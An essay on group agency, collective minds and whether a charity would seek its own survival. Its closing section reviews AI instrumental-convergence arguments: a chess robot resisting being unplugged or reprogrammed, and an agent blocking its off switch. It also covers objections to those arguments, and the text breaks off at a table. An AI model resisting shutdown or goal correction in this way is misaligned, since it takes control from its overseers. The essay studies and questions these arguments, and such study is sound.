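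Members' views can be close enough without full agreement if the members can line up from left to right so that, on each question, everyone who says yes stands on one side of everyone who says no. With an odd number of members, majority voting then always gives the opinions of the person in the middle, which are consistent. Suppose the doctor loses faith in the ministry and now rejects both premises. The board can line up as treasurer, nurse and doctor, and the majority agrees with the nurse that the disease has gone, that nobody else can take over, and that the charity should stay open.

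Letting one person decide works for any pattern of opinions, but the group's judgments may then be only that person's. List and Pettit suggest that this person might step in only when the votes conflict, and that the other members could appeal. They think company directors have roughly this role, since shareholders can revolt.

Voting on the premises requires the members to agree on which propositions count as premises. The charity's charter settles this, but many groups have no such document. One member may first ask whether the disease has gone and then decide whether the charity should close. Another may be so sure that the charity should stay open that they doubt its work is finished.

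If the group gives up completeness, it needs a high threshold. List and Pettit show that with *k* connected questions, the group can avoid contradictions by accepting only what more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the members support. The charity has three questions, so it needs more than two-thirds, or at least seven votes on a board of nine. If fewer than a third of the members reject each of three propositions, at least one member accepts all three. That member is consistent, so the propositions can't contradict one another.

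The board of three would need unanimity, which it does not have on any question. List and Pettit describe a group in this position as being in "suspended animation". The charity would stay open by default, although nobody, including the charity itself, had judged that it should.

### What the members' votes leave open

Two boards whose members vote the same way on closing can reach opposite decisions, so the members' opinions on closing aren't enough to predict what a charity will do. Suppose a second charity has a treasurer who accepts both premises, and a nurse and doctor who reject both. Its members oppose closing by two to one, as the first board's do. But a majority of them reject each premise, so this charity stays open while the first one closes.

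In *Redundant Group Agency*, Moen retells an example by Franz Dietrich and List in which subgroups decide different questions. A medical committee at the charity might decide whether the disease has gone, and a legal committee whether the charity must close if it has. The doctors think the disease has gone but that the charter does not require closure. The lawyers think the disease has not gone but that the charter would require closure if it had. Everyone therefore wants the charity to stay open, but it closes because it combines the doctors' finding that the disease has gone with the lawyers' finding that it must then close.

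None of this requires a group mind separate from the members. Everything the members think, together with how the charity is organised, determines what the charity will decide. Philosophers call this kind of dependence *supervenience*, and List and Pettit examined it in *Group agency and supervenience*. The group's judgments depend on the members' judgments taken together, but its judgment on one question need not follow from theirs on that question.

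A goal has to last longer than a single decision. List and Pettit describe how past votes come to constrain a group. A political party announces in January that it will cut taxes, and in June that it will spend more on defence. In September it must decide whether to cut other spending. Different majorities might have supported the tax cut and the defence plan, while most members oppose cuts elsewhere. If the party keeps both commitments, it adopts a programme of cuts that most members do not want. It may pursue the programme for years, and new members will have to work with it. Pettit calls groups that bind themselves in this way "social integrates" and argues that they are intentional subjects, and even a kind of person.

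List and Pettit (2011) claim on this basis, in *Group agency*, that there really are group agents over and above the individuals who compose them. Hobbes's commonwealth under a king would not qualify, because its attitudes are simply the king's.

### Real agents without equal standing

List and Pettit combine this realism with normative individualism. They think a group agent can have duties and that people can hold it to account for breaking them, but that this does not give it the same rights as a human being. They think the law should give a group whatever rights and powers are good for individuals, and no more.

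French's claim that corporations are full moral persons had alarmed Velasquez, partly because of its possible consequences. List and Pettit's position avoids much of that danger. If the relief charity has resolved to close, the reasons to honour its resolution are that donors relied on the charter when they gave money and that patients elsewhere need the money. The fact that the charity made the resolution is not in itself a reason. If closing would harm people, the charity's attachment to its own conclusion should not prevent people from changing the charter.

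The founders can also choose a structure that suits these purposes. They can list the conditions for closing and let the board vote only on those, give the medical question to people with medical knowledge, set the thresholds, and allow appeals. Each choice changes what the charity will conclude from the same opinions, so the founders have some control over its goals even though they can't choose its future members.

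### Rovane's divided members

On List and Pettit's account, the nurse who loses the vote remains the same whole person. Rovane (2019), a philosopher at Columbia University, thinks forming a group agent typically changes its members much more.

According to Rovane, something is a single agent when it has a point of view from which it considers its thoughts together, removes contradictions and decides what to do in light of them all. This *rational unity* takes effort and commitment, and a human being does not get it just by having one brain. It may cover the thoughts of a whole human life, part of one, or parts of several. Rovane therefore sees a group agent as the same kind of thing as an individual agent, but larger.

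The group's unity can divide the thinking of its members. In the boardroom, the nurse reasons from the charity's findings that the disease has gone and that the ministry can look after the patients. She concludes that the charity should close and starts drafting letters to the staff. At home she reasons from her own beliefs and concludes that it should stay open. If she had to make all her thoughts consistent, she would have to change her mind or fight the decision. On Rovane's view, she need not do either, because some of her thinking belongs to the charity's point of view and the rest to a smaller one of her own.

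Rousseau's citizens avoid this. They remain whole individuals and ask together what is good for all of them. Rovane accepts that this might be possible under the special conditions Rousseau described, but thinks it a poor model for companies, armies or orchestras. If it were a good model, groups would exist only to serve the aims their members already had as individuals.

It is not clear that the nurse has to be divided. She might hold a single view, that the charity should stay open but she ought to respect a vote she has lost. People who lose elections often think this way. Rovane's description seems a better fit for someone who spends decades reasoning as the firm does and rarely asks whether they agree with it, though even then it would be hard to tell a divided person from a person with two jobs.

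Rovane argues that List and Pettit's position is unstable because they treat groups as real agents but reserve a special status for human-sized ones. If this is right, normative individualism becomes harder to defend. List and Pettit could reply that feeling matters as well as agency, and that the nurse can suffer while the charity probably cannot. That reply would depend on facts about consciousness, and the discursive dilemma is not about consciousness.

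Rovane's group agent has something close to a self, since its point of view belongs to no single member. But that point of view forms around a project. If the project is to end a disease, the theory does not require the group to want to continue after it succeeds.

### Ludwig's individuals

Kirk Ludwig, an American philosopher of action, denies that we need group agents. In two books published in 2016 and 2017, he tries to show that every true statement about what a group does can be restated in terms of individuals.

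Ludwig analyzes "The friends carried a piano upstairs" without treating the group as a single agent, even though none of the friends carried the piano alone. He says there was one event, the piano's going upstairs, and each of the friends, and nobody else, helped to bring it about. They did so intentionally if each intended that they do it together under a shared plan. Institutions are more complicated because a few people can act for everyone and because members come and go. Ludwig explains how a few can act for everyone by the roles that people accept. When a spokesperson announces that a charity will close, this counts as the charity's announcement because its members have agreed to treat the spokesperson's statements as the charity's. He explains turnover as different people filling the roles at different times.

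This gives Velasquez a better answer to the discursive dilemma. No employee in List and Pettit's company intends to give up the pay rise when the voting starts, but each may intend that they all do whatever the premises imply. The result therefore starts with the members' intention to follow a procedure.

List and Pettit can accept much of this, since they also believe that a group consists of nothing more than organised individuals. They would add that an outsider can often predict what the charity will do next better from its findings and charter than from interviewing the board. They then disagree with Ludwig mostly about whether a pattern that individuals produce justifies speaking of another agent. If it does not, there is no extra being that could have feelings or interests, but the charity's official goal can still differ from what its members want.

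### Members who vote dishonestly

In 2019, Moen disputed the claim that treating groups as agents helps us to predict them. Moen uses a test that List and Pettit accept from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We assume that a system is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett's favourite example is a chess computer, whose moves we predict by asking what a good player would do, because tracing its circuits would take too long. If this method predicts a system's behaviour better than any other, the system counts as an agent.

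Moen argues that we often can't understand a group by treating it as a rational believer, because its members have reasons to lie. In Moen's example, everyone in a political party believes that greenhouse gases cause global warming, but two-thirds do not think that this obliges the party to support cutting emissions. Those members vote against the scientific claim to make sure that the party will not support the cuts. The party then officially denies something that all its members believe and all the evidence supports. We can easily understand this denial by looking at what the members want, but not by treating the party as a rational believer.

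In this example, the majority could defeat the policy without lying, because an honest vote would still reject the claim that warming obliges the party to act. Moen answers that lying is an easy safeguard in case other members change their minds or turn out to be lying themselves.

The charity's board is a clearer example. If all three members vote honestly on the premises, the charity closes. The nurse can prevent this on her own by voting that the charity has not met its goal, even though she believes it has. The doctor sincerely believes it has not, so the premise fails two to one. The charity stays open on the ground that the disease survives, though only one of the three members believes this.

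Voting on the premises keeps the charity consistent because its decision on closing no longer depends on the votes on closing. But voting this way also gives the nurse a reason to lie. If the board voted directly on closing, she could get what she wanted by voting honestly. The procedure that lets a group reach conclusions of its own therefore also gives members a reason to manipulate it.

List and Pettit know this, as Moen acknowledges. In their 2011 book they argue that a group needs a structure in which no member can gain by misreporting a judgment. They show that a voting rule achieves this if the group settles every question separately and extra support for a proposition can never cause the group to reject it. Such a rule is usually impossible when the questions are connected. They also suggest changing what members care about, so that they care more about getting the reasons right than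 about getting their preferred result. They think this might happen where people want one another's esteem and give it to those who vote in good faith.

Moen replies that this makes group agency an ideal, whereas List and Pettit promised a theory that would work for real people "who behave strategically when this is expedient". But the charity could also ask outside health inspectors to judge whether the disease has gone. If they have no stake in the charity's survival, they have less reason to lie. This would not help with questions that only insiders can answer, but it would not require anyone to become more virtuous.

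Pettit's earlier work with Frank Jackson suggests another reply. They argued that large-scale and small-scale explanations can both be informative, depending on what we want to know. A supplier wondering whether the charity will renew its drug contract needs to know only the official finding that the disease survives. Someone wondering how the charity could have reached that finding needs to know about the nurse. Moen accepts that the two kinds of explanation can complement each other, but thinks group-level explanations will often add nothing useful.

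Moen's objection is strongest where members care a great deal about the outcome, as they probably do when their jobs are at stake. It does not show, and Moen does not claim, that group agency is always redundant. A board whose members vote honestly, or whose lies do not change the result, can still adopt a goal that most of them reject. In the case of the relief charity, honest voting leads the board to close the charity even though its members want it to stay open, while strategic voting keeps it open as they wish.

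### Whether a group's own goal favours the group

A different charter could reverse the result. Suppose it told the charity to *continue* if and only if some need remained and no other body could meet it as well. If the treasurer accepted both premises, the nurse only one and the doctor only the other, most members would want to close. But a board that followed the majority view on each premise would keep the charity open. So the discursive dilemma can lead a group either to end itself or to survive, depending on what the founders wrote and which premises the members accept.

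List and Pettit also describe groups that depart from what their members believe because the members would rather conform than tell the truth. Each board member might privately think that the charity's work is over but expect all the others to vote to carry on. No single vote would then change the result, so nobody has much reason to stand out, and the board votes unanimously to carry on, against what every member believes. The charity might survive for years like this, though neither its members nor its charter gave it survival as a goal.

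A goal of survival might be easier to detect in a group that uses the procedure Pettit favours. In Moen's account, members vote on each question, look at the results together and, if these conflict, discuss which answer to change. Suppose the charity's board finds that it has accepted both premises but rejected closing. It could accept closing, reopen the question of whether the disease has gone, or decide that the ministry is not ready. Any of these would make its judgments consistent, and there may be good evidence for any of them.

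If successive boards always reopened whichever premise threatened the charity, that would suggest a self-regarding goal. Another board using the same procedure might close the charity because the evidence supported closing it. A group can therefore have a goal that most or even all of its members reject, but that goal need not be self-preservation.

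## Whether people can imagine a group mind without an ego, 1901 to 2025

The argument from imagination implies that the relief charity's founders would never think of writing a closing date into its charter, because they would model the charity's mind, including its ego, on their own.

No philosopher has publicly endorsed this argument, though some writers have come close. In 2009 Tim Christie imagined a society whose members share one another's experiences, like the Borg in *Star Trek*, and asked how its morality would differ from ours. Danaher and Petersen's *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* quotes his answer that the differences would be so great that "it is hard to imagine". But Christie was writing about the society's morality, not its ego, and he called the differences hard to imagine, not unimaginable.

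The blog post *Maybe we're already part of a hive mind* uses the same kind of reasoning without stating it as a general rule. After watching the first episodes of *Pluribus*, a 2025 television series in which nearly all of humanity becomes one contented mind, its author doubted that such a mind would be content. Impulses in an animal's brain compete for control of the body, and the author expects the same in a real hive mind. The author models the hive on a familiar kind of mind, but copies its inner conflict, which is different from selfishness.

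### Minds known from one's own case

The first premise, that people know minds only from their own case, would matter less if people thought about groups in an entirely different way from persons. *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions* (Jenkins, Dodell-Feder and colleagues, 2014) presents evidence that they don't. Participants read about the beliefs and wishes of persons and groups, and predicted what a person or a group would do, while researchers scanned their brains. The regions that people use to think about other minds were similarly active for groups and persons. Similar activity does not prove similar thoughts, but it suggests that people use much the same mental processes to understand a company as to understand a neighbour.

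In another experiment, Jenkins and colleagues gave eight short stories to 116 students and staff at Yale. In one story, a community association has to choose music for an event. Some members want punk and can't stand classical music, others want classical and dislike punk, and the association settles on classic rock. On a scale from 1 ("no") to 7 ("yes"), some participants rated whether the association preferred classic rock, while others rated whether any member did or whether each member did. Across the four stories of this type, participants agreed that the group had the belief or wish in question but were far less willing to ascribe it to any of its members.

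Other stories reversed the pattern. In one, the members of an organisation that fights the death penalty all enjoy American history, so they start a historical society with exactly the same members. In stories like this one, participants ascribed the wish to end the death penalty to the members but not to the historical society. People can therefore think of a group that lacks a goal all its members share. They can probably do the same with survival, and picture a charity that does not care whether it lasts, run by people who all want to live.

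The second premise, that people's own minds are self-interested, is true of nearly everyone but gives the argument little support. A nurse who sits up all night with a dying patient may hardly think of herself for hours, and she could base her picture of a collective mind on those hours. People can also leave out parts of their own minds when they imagine another, as when a sighted person works out a good deal about how a blind neighbour crosses the road. The argument requires people to copy their own minds whole, and neither premise shows that they must.

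Some people also say that they lack the usual kind of self. Danaher and Petersen mention the philosopher Galen Strawson, who describes his life as a succession of short-lived selves connected by little except a body. The philosopher Derek Parfit stopped believing that personal identity was a deep further fact and felt that "the walls of my glass tunnel disappeared". Buddhists of the Abhidharma tradition hold that attachment to a self leads to greed, pride and jealousy. These reports concern how people represent themselves more than what they want, and Strawson presumably still protects himself from harm. But if the reports are accurate, "one's own case" differs from person to person, and a Buddhist monk might start from a mind with much less ego than the argument assumes.

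### What people ascribe to a corporation

The third step is that people attribute an ego to every collective mind. Experiments can test this, at least for ordinary companies. In 2008 the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people to rate sentences about an invented company, Acme Corporation, from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). The table gives some of the average ratings, as reported in Reuter's *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness* and Sytsma and Machery's *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*.

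| What the sentence says about Acme | Average rating |
|---|---|
| It intends to release a new product | 6.3 |
| It regrets its recent decision | 6.1 |
| It is upset about a court's ruling | 5.3 |
| It is experiencing great joy | 3.7 |
| It is feeling regret | 2.8 |
| It is feeling upset | 1.9 |

Knobe and Prinz concluded that people readily ascribe intentions, beliefs and even regret to a company but do not think it feels anything. They also told participants about a chair that a sorceress had enchanted to think, plan and complain. When asked whether the chair could feel happy or sad, participants gave an average rating of 5.6, compared with 1.8 for the company Acme. Since a chair's body is also very different from a human's, Knobe and Prinz suggested that people are reluctant to attribute feelings to Acme because it is made up of other agents.

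Sytsma and Machery's simpler explanation is that a company can't smile, cry or wag its tail. The enchanted chair is at least an individual and can behave like one. They asked 22 people at the University of Pittsburgh to rate sentences about Acme's behaviour. "Acme Corporation is eating a burrito with hot sauce" scored 1.2, while a sentence about Acme suing a competitor scored 6.2. This gap is about as large as the gap between feelings and intentions, which they found again when they repeated the original experiment with 51 people. Participants might therefore have rejected "Acme is feeling upset" because they could not think of anything Acme would do to show it.

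Arico (2010), in *Folk Psychology, Consciousness, and Context Effects*, noticed another problem. Knobe and Prinz had compared "upset about the court's recent ruling" with "feeling upset", so the sentences differed in two ways. Arico varied the two separately, with about sixty participants. Adding the word "feeling" made no significant difference. "McDonalds is feeling upset" sounded odd, but adding a reason, the ruling, made it sound more natural. Adding a reason made no difference when the sentence was about a man called Donald. With so few participants, Arico could have missed a small effect of "feeling", but this word alone is unlikely to explain the large gaps in the table.

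The reluctance also varies between cultures. Huebner, Bruno and Sarkissian (2010), in *What Does the Nation of China Think About Phenomenal States?*, put similar sentences to students in the United States and Hong Kong. Both samples found it odder to ascribe feelings to groups than to individuals, but the gap was smaller in Hong Kong. Arico notes that the Hong Kong students took the survey in English and studied in English, so they may not represent East Asia well. Huebner and colleagues also cite earlier research in which Western participants, but not East Asian ones, judged individuals to be more like single agents than groups are. They suspect that the intuition that a group cannot have a mind is partly Western.

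Researchers also disagree about whom people have in mind when they say that a company wants something. Phelan, Arico and Nichols (2013), in *Thinking things and feeling things*, argue that people generally mean its members. When participants had to replace the company's name with a pronoun, they tended to choose a plural one, whether the sentence was about an intention or a feeling. Jenkins and colleagues' story about classic rock is hard to explain this way, because no member had the preference. Michael and Szigeti (2018) also argue against this view in *The Group Knobe Effect*. Knobe had found that people tend to call a foreseen side effect intentional if it is harmful but not if it is helpful. Michael and Szigeti found the same pattern in judgments about groups, even when the wording made clear that the intention belonged to the group as a whole. People probably mean the members in some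 sentences and the group itself in others.

These findings count against the claim that people project a full self onto groups. Participants in Pittsburgh accepted that Acme had intentions and beliefs, but resisted the idea that it was in pain or vividly imagining a purple square. People seem less willing to attribute a felt self to a company than any other part of an ego.

But none of these experiments tested whether people think a group wants to survive. Several of the wishes that sounded most natural for Acme concern its image and its place in the market. That fits a company that looks after itself, but companies do have such goals, so participants did not need to invent them. In a better test, some participants would read about a charity that has wiped out the disease it was set up to fight, and say whether they expect it to try to carry on. Others would read the same story about a lone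 doctor who had set out to cure the disease. If participants were more likely to expect the charity to try to carry on than the doctor, that would be evidence that people are especially suspicious of groups, though they might only be thinking of the staff's salaries.

### Hives with and without a queen

Novelists and screenwriters can invent any collective they like, so fiction is in some ways a better test of imagination than a survey about companies. Rao knew of no positive example in mainstream fiction, but mentions in a footnote that the creators of the Borg may have taken a positive idea, the planetary mind Gaia in Isaac Asimov's novels, and turned it into a negative one. In *Foundation's Edge*, a 1982 bestseller, Asimov's hero chooses a galaxy-wide version of Gaia as the future of humanity.

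Rao is right about most of the rest. SFE's *Hive Minds*, an entry in an encyclopedia of science fiction, reports that most novels about hivelike human societies present the idea as repugnant. It lists H. G. Wells's *The First Men in the Moon* (1901) as the first of many stories about an alien hive. Wells's moon people shape each worker's body for a single job and drug workers to sleep when they have nothing to do. The workers have hardly any ego, but Wells did not make the society as a whole selfless. He put a ruler above them, the Grand Lunar, who is mostly an enormous brain. When a human visitor describes war to this ruler, the moon people apparently silence the visitor so that no more humans will come.

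Olaf Stapledon went further in *Last and First Men* (1930), a history of humanity over the next two billion years. The last human species lives on Neptune, and its members can join for a time in a single mind. When they discover that the sun is about to destroy them, they grieve, but they spend their remaining strength scattering seeds that might start life elsewhere. They behave more like a bumblebee colony in autumn than like an ego trying to preserve itself. The book is a chronicle with almost no characters or dialogue, so Stapledon did not need a villain or anyone for a hero to argue with.

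Television needs individual characters, as the history of the Borg shows. According to SlashFilm's *Star Trek's Writers Didn't Invent The Borg Queen*, viewers first met the Borg in 1989 as a collective with a single machine consciousness and one goal, to grow. It had no leader, and nobody could bargain with it. In 1990 the writers had the Borg capture the starship's captain and use him as their spokesman. The 1996 film *First Contact* gave the Borg a queen who was emotional, seductive and easy to trick.

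The headline credits an executive with the Borg queen, but the film's co-writer Brannon Braga remembers the writers coming up with her after an executive complained that the Borg were boring zombies and said "you need a voice". Braga thinks the executive was Jonathan Dolgen, the head of Paramount and a devoted fan of the series. The complaint led the writers to think of a bee colony, and then of a queen.

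For seven years, millions of viewers had followed stories about a collective with no ruler, and they could imagine it well enough to fear it. The early Borg did have a self-regarding final goal, since they wanted to grow for its own sake, but they lacked the vanity and desire that the queen later supplied. Dolgen's complaint was about drama, so the writers' solution is better evidence for the argument from imagination. When they needed a voice for a hive, they modelled the hive on a human monarchy, although a real honeybee queen lays eggs and commands nobody. Orson Scott Card had done something similar in *Ender's Game*, whose insect-like aliens do all their thinking in their queens.

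Other writers have separated the parts of an ego more carefully. In Bruce Sterling's story "Swarm" (1982), a vast alien hive lives without intelligence most of the time and produces an intelligent member only when an intelligent species threatens it. The hive defends itself very well, but for most of its history it has no self to think about. In Theodore Sturgeon's *More Than Human* (1953), a group of children with different powers act as one being. *Hive and Distributed Mind* (Matthews, 2023) describes how this being does terrible things under its leader, Gerry, until a young man called Hip joins it as its conscience. The being becomes good by gaining a member with a particular role, much as a charity might by appointing outside inspectors.

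The hive in *Pluribus* has even less of an ego. The Hastings Center's *The Benign Zombies of Pluribus* describes a hive that has ended war and racism and is loath to hurt even the dozen or so people who are immune to it. Hostility from these people sends the hive's members into shock and kills many of them. The hive will not slaughter an animal or even pick an apple, although it expects many of its members to starve as a result. But it does not much mind losing individuals as long as the whole endures. It also works steadily to absorb the immune people and to send the signal that created it to other planets.

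Whether this drive to spread amounts to an ego depends on the reason for it. If the hive wants more members to make itself larger, it has a final self-regarding goal. But it seems to believe that joining is the best thing that could happen to anyone, so it may be more like a missionary, who wants converts for their own good. The series shows that its creator, Vince Gilligan, could imagine a collective without malice, vanity or rivalry. It is much weaker evidence that he could not have imagined one without the urge to spread, because the plot needs that urge whatever the hive's reason for it. The immune heroine would have little reason to fight a hive that left her alone.

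The argument from imagination is strongest for stories narrated by the collective itself. Peter Watts's "The Things" retells the film *The Thing* from the point of view of the alien, which absorbs other creatures and calls this communion. Matthews quotes its description of its former life, "I was an explorer, an ambassador, a missionary", and its pity for the loneliness of human beings. This alien is proud, nostalgic and determined to survive, much like a human narrator. Some of this comes from storytelling convention, since a first-person narrator has to want something. But people may also put themselves into a collective when they try to imagine *being* one.

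### A defence of the hivemind

If Danaher and Petersen seriously considered a collective mind without an ego, their paper disproves the argument's weaker conclusion, that nobody ever has. They define a hivemind in the broad sense as individuals who together form a further agent of some moral significance, which would include many companies and couples. In the narrow sense, the individuals have dissolved into the whole and no longer matter separately. Between these extremes, members can share more or less of their reasoning, such as their beliefs and plans, and of their experience. Danaher and Petersen illustrate the choice to join a hivemind by imagining a polite version of the Borg that visits Earth and invites each of us to merge.

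Danaher and Petersen first argue that we should be open to the possibility that our present moral views are wrong, including the view that individuals matter most. Moral views have changed dramatically, and a European man of the late 1700s would probably have accepted slavery and denied women equal rights. They add that the focus on individuals is fairly recent and mainly Western. They answer Christie's worry about strangeness by arguing that people could approach a hivemind gradually. A grandmother might first watch a baby's steps through a parent's eyes, for example, and each stage would seem attractive to people used to the one before.

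This is grounds for curiosity but not much more. Slavery and the subjection of women ended when people began to give moral weight to individuals they had previously ignored. One could conclude from the same history that morality improves as it takes individuals more seriously, which would be a reason to be wary of a society in which individuals no longer matter.

The second argument, that a hivemind could be desirable, has four parts. A shared mind would remove the barriers that lovers and friends want to overcome. Large problems, such as curing cancer, already require more knowledge than one person can hold. Individualism makes people partial to themselves, so a mind without separate selves would be perfectly impartial. Finally, people find meaning in belonging to something larger than themselves, and those who merged with a lasting collective might in some sense escape death.

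The part about impartiality is most relevant to whether the hivemind has an ego. A single mind has no reason to prefer one of its former members to another, so quarrels between them would disappear. But this impartiality need not extend to outsiders. Like Rousseau's republic, a hivemind that had absorbed one country might still attack another. Its impartiality would be complete only if everyone joined, and the hive in *Pluribus* could use that as a reason to absorb the last few people.

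The promise of escaping death also appeals to the self-interest that the merger is supposed to dissolve. Someone who joins to live longer may be disappointed, since it's unclear whether anything that survives in the hivemind would be that person.

Danaher and Petersen consider three objections. The first is that people cannot give up individuality. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that a person has to settle on a single plan because several motives share one body, which can do only one thing at a time. Christie adds that humans, unlike bees, are separate organisms. Danaher and Petersen reply that human culture already resembles a hive, that Parfit, Strawson and many Buddhists seem to manage without a strong sense of self, and that technology might one day connect bodies. They also suggest that a hivemind could be a larger individual, which would keep much of what people value about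 being individuals.

According to that last reply, the members lose their separate egos and the hivemind may acquire a larger one. The paper is mostly about selfless members and doesn't discuss at length whether the hivemind would want to preserve or enlarge itself, so it only comes close to considering a collective without an ego. Stapledon's last humans and Rousseau's Sovereign are clearer counterexamples to the claim that nobody has considered such a collective.

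The second objection is that communist and nationalist regimes also put the group first, and killed millions of people. Danaher and Petersen answer that these regimes were not trying to create a single mind, and that what failed without the technology might work with it. This answer is only partly reassuring. The victims suffered because their rulers decided that individuals could be sacrificed for the whole, and leaders would face the same temptation during a long transition to a single mind, while people were still separate.

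The last objection is that nobody can validly consent to dissolve into a hivemind, since they couldn't change their mind later, just as most people think nobody can validly agree to become a slave. Danaher and Petersen reply that a slave is still a person who has lost their freedom, whereas a complete merger would leave nobody to miss it. They think merging is more like choosing euthanasia, and recommend trying milder forms first. The comparison is fair, but it makes a merger sound much less attractive than the promise of a longer life did.

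### What a failure of imagination would prove

A collective without an ego might exist even if nobody could picture one. Nobody can picture a four-dimensional cube, but anyone can work out that it has sixteen corners, because a square has four, a cube has eight, and each new dimension doubles the number. Stapledon's success in imagining a selfless collective also does not prove that one could exist, because inventors have pictured impossible things, such as perpetual motion machines, in great detail.

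People can also describe something without imagining what it would be like to be it. A zoologist can explain how a bat finds a moth by echo without knowing how this feels to the bat. Huebner and colleagues remark that the question "What is it like to be Microsoft?" perplexes both philosophers and students. If a company feels nothing, there is nothing for them to imagine, so their perplexity does not show a failure of imagination.

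Trying to imagine being a charity may even lead people to attribute to it the ego that the cynic expects to find. Someone who imagines its closure from the inside has to use their own point of view, including their fear of death. The charity's founders can write a closing date into its charter without imagining its closure this way.

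## Whether a collective must protect itself to pursue its goals, 2008 to 2025

The relief charity's founders could write a closing date into its charter, but a thousand people might still be sick when that date arrived. A board that cared only about those patients would then want to keep the charity open, without believing that the charity itself wanted to survive. More generally, according to an argument first made about machines, almost any goal gives an agent a reason to preserve itself, so a group might behave as if it had an ego just because it pursued its goals effectively.

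### The chess robot and the charity

The argument comes from *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), a computer science paper published in a conference volume in 2008. It predicts that advanced AI systems will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody deliberately counteracts them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. The robot will try to stop people from unplugging it, even though nobody has given it a fear of death, because an unplugged robot wins no games. It will also protect its goal, because a robot reprogrammed to play checkers as well would play less chess.

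Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, put the argument more generally and avoided the word "drive", which suggests a psychological tug. People don't have a drive to fill out their tax returns, but most do it because it saves them trouble. Applied to any agent, the argument runs:

1. The agent has a goal that lies at least partly in the future.
2. If the agent still exists then, and still has the goal, it can do things that help to achieve it.
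3. So, in many situations, the goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent survives.
4. An agent that is good at choosing means will therefore tend to protect itself, even if it places no value on survival for its own sake.

Each of these steps can apply to a group as well as a machine. If the relief charity can treat 1,000 patients and nobody else can treat any, closing it would leave all 1,000 untreated. Bostrom argues that resources are useful for nearly any goal, so the charity also has a reason to want more money and staff. Much of what the cynic takes for an ego could therefore be ordinary competence at pursuing a goal.

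But the chess robot makes the argument look stronger than it is, because the robot's goal is that *it* should win games, and no other robot can do that for it. A charity may want patients to recover, whoever treats them. It then has a reason to survive only as long as nobody else would do the work equally well.

Survival also involves something different for groups than for people. Bostrom points out that a program that can copy itself or move to another computer need not care much about any particular copy. It has most reason to preserve its goal, and Bostrom suggests that the goal's continuity might be a key part of survival for such agents. Groups are rather like these programs. The charity can replace all its staff, split in two, or transfer its patients' records, and the doctors who understand them, to another body. If the goal continues there, the charity has little reason, on this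 argument, to protect its own name and legal existence.

This makes the polio foundation's change of cause in 1958 harder to explain as mere competence. On Bostrom's account, a goal-driven agent should be more willing to give up its body than its goal, but the foundation kept its organisation and found it a new goal. Omohundro allows that a system may accept a change to its goals if the alternative is destruction, and that a very poor one may agree to promote a marketer's products for payment. But it would accept such a bargain to save part of its original goal. The foundation did keep working on polio, though much less of that work remained by then.

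### Reasons to doubt the argument

An agent with several goals may have good reason not to survive. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that survival can help with one goal while hindering others, so we can't infer that an agent will protect itself without knowing all its goals and how it weighs them. The charity might want to treat patients but also to keep its promise to donors to close this year. Staying open would let it treat patients but break the promise.

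Something can also be useful to have but not worth pursuing. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives the example of being a billionaire, which would help with many of a person's ends, though trying to become one would take too much time and probably fail. Gallow also imagines a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to fetch someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources or improve itself would only delay the milk. A charity that spends three years building an unassailable reserve may likewise let patients die whom it could have treated with the money.

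Gallow then asks whether we should expect a rational agent to favour survival if we know nothing about what it wants. The model assigns each possible outcome a number for how well it would satisfy the agent. We expect the same satisfaction from every outcome, and each number is as likely to be above this average by any given amount as below it by the same amount. The numbers are also independent of one another. The difference in expected satisfaction between any two acts, such as surviving and shutting down, is therefore as likely to be positive as negative, so the agent is as likely to prefer shutting down as surviving.

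When there are three or more acts to choose from, some are more likely to be chosen than others. Suppose one act leads to a certain outcome and another has an even chance of leading to either of two outcomes. If the value of each outcome is drawn from a bell curve, the expected satisfaction of the uncertain act varies only about 71 per cent as much, because good and bad outcomes partly offset each other. The certain act is therefore more likely to be either the best or the worst of several. So in the model, there is a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. This bias need not favour survival, since keeping a new and disruptive agent running may leave more to chance than ending it.

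Gallow does find some support for Bostrom. The agent is more likely than not to preserve its desires, and it tends to favour acts that leave it more choices later. A charity that stays open usually has more choices than one that has closed, so favouring such acts could sometimes lead a charity to stay open. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects to a similar argument on the grounds that an agent can value its options without valuing them above everything else.

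Founders do not choose a charity's desires at random, however. People set up organisations mostly for work that takes years, and survival is usually useful for such work. Gallow's result is therefore weak evidence of how often real charities will protect themselves. It does suggest that being rational gives an agent no general bias towards survival, only towards things that sometimes require it, such as keeping its choices open. How strongly a charity protects itself therefore depends largely on its goals, which its founders choose and can change.

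In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even the claim that a rational agent will preserve its goals. An agent is irrational about means if it has a goal and doesn't do what the goal requires, but it can't fail in this way once it has dropped the goal. By this reasoning, the polio foundation made no mistake about means when it took up birth defects. The argument seems less convincing before the change. A board that still wants to end polio, and can see that next year's board will spend the money on something else, has an obvious reason to restrict how the next board can spend it.

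Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth" in the related claim that power is useful for most goals. But the claim may not help us predict much, because we often can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power until we know its goals. If the charity joined the health ministry, for instance, it would gain the use of public hospitals but lose control of its budget. Tarsney thinks the claim is more useful for predicting what agents will do when they have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and few charities have that chance.

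### A successor that could treat more patients

Despite these objections, the charity still has a good reason to survive while it is the best available way to achieve its goal. A clear test of its motives therefore requires a better alternative. Suppose another organization offers to take over and could treat 1,500 patients with the money that now treats 1,000. A charity that cared only about patients would accept the offer.

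Thorstad sets out a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about agents that can influence whether somebody presses their off switch. Under certain assumptions, an agent that expects to do better switched on will prevent anyone from pressing the switch, and one that expects to do better switched off will press the switch itself. The same reasoning applies to a charity whose donors are about to vote on closing it, if what the charity tells them affects the result. If it expects to do better closed, it will even ask them to close it.

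| What the charity does | Chance that it closes | Expected patients if nobody takes over | Expected patients if the successor takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns to stay open | 20% | 800 | 1,100 |
| Says nothing | 50% | 500 | 1,250 |
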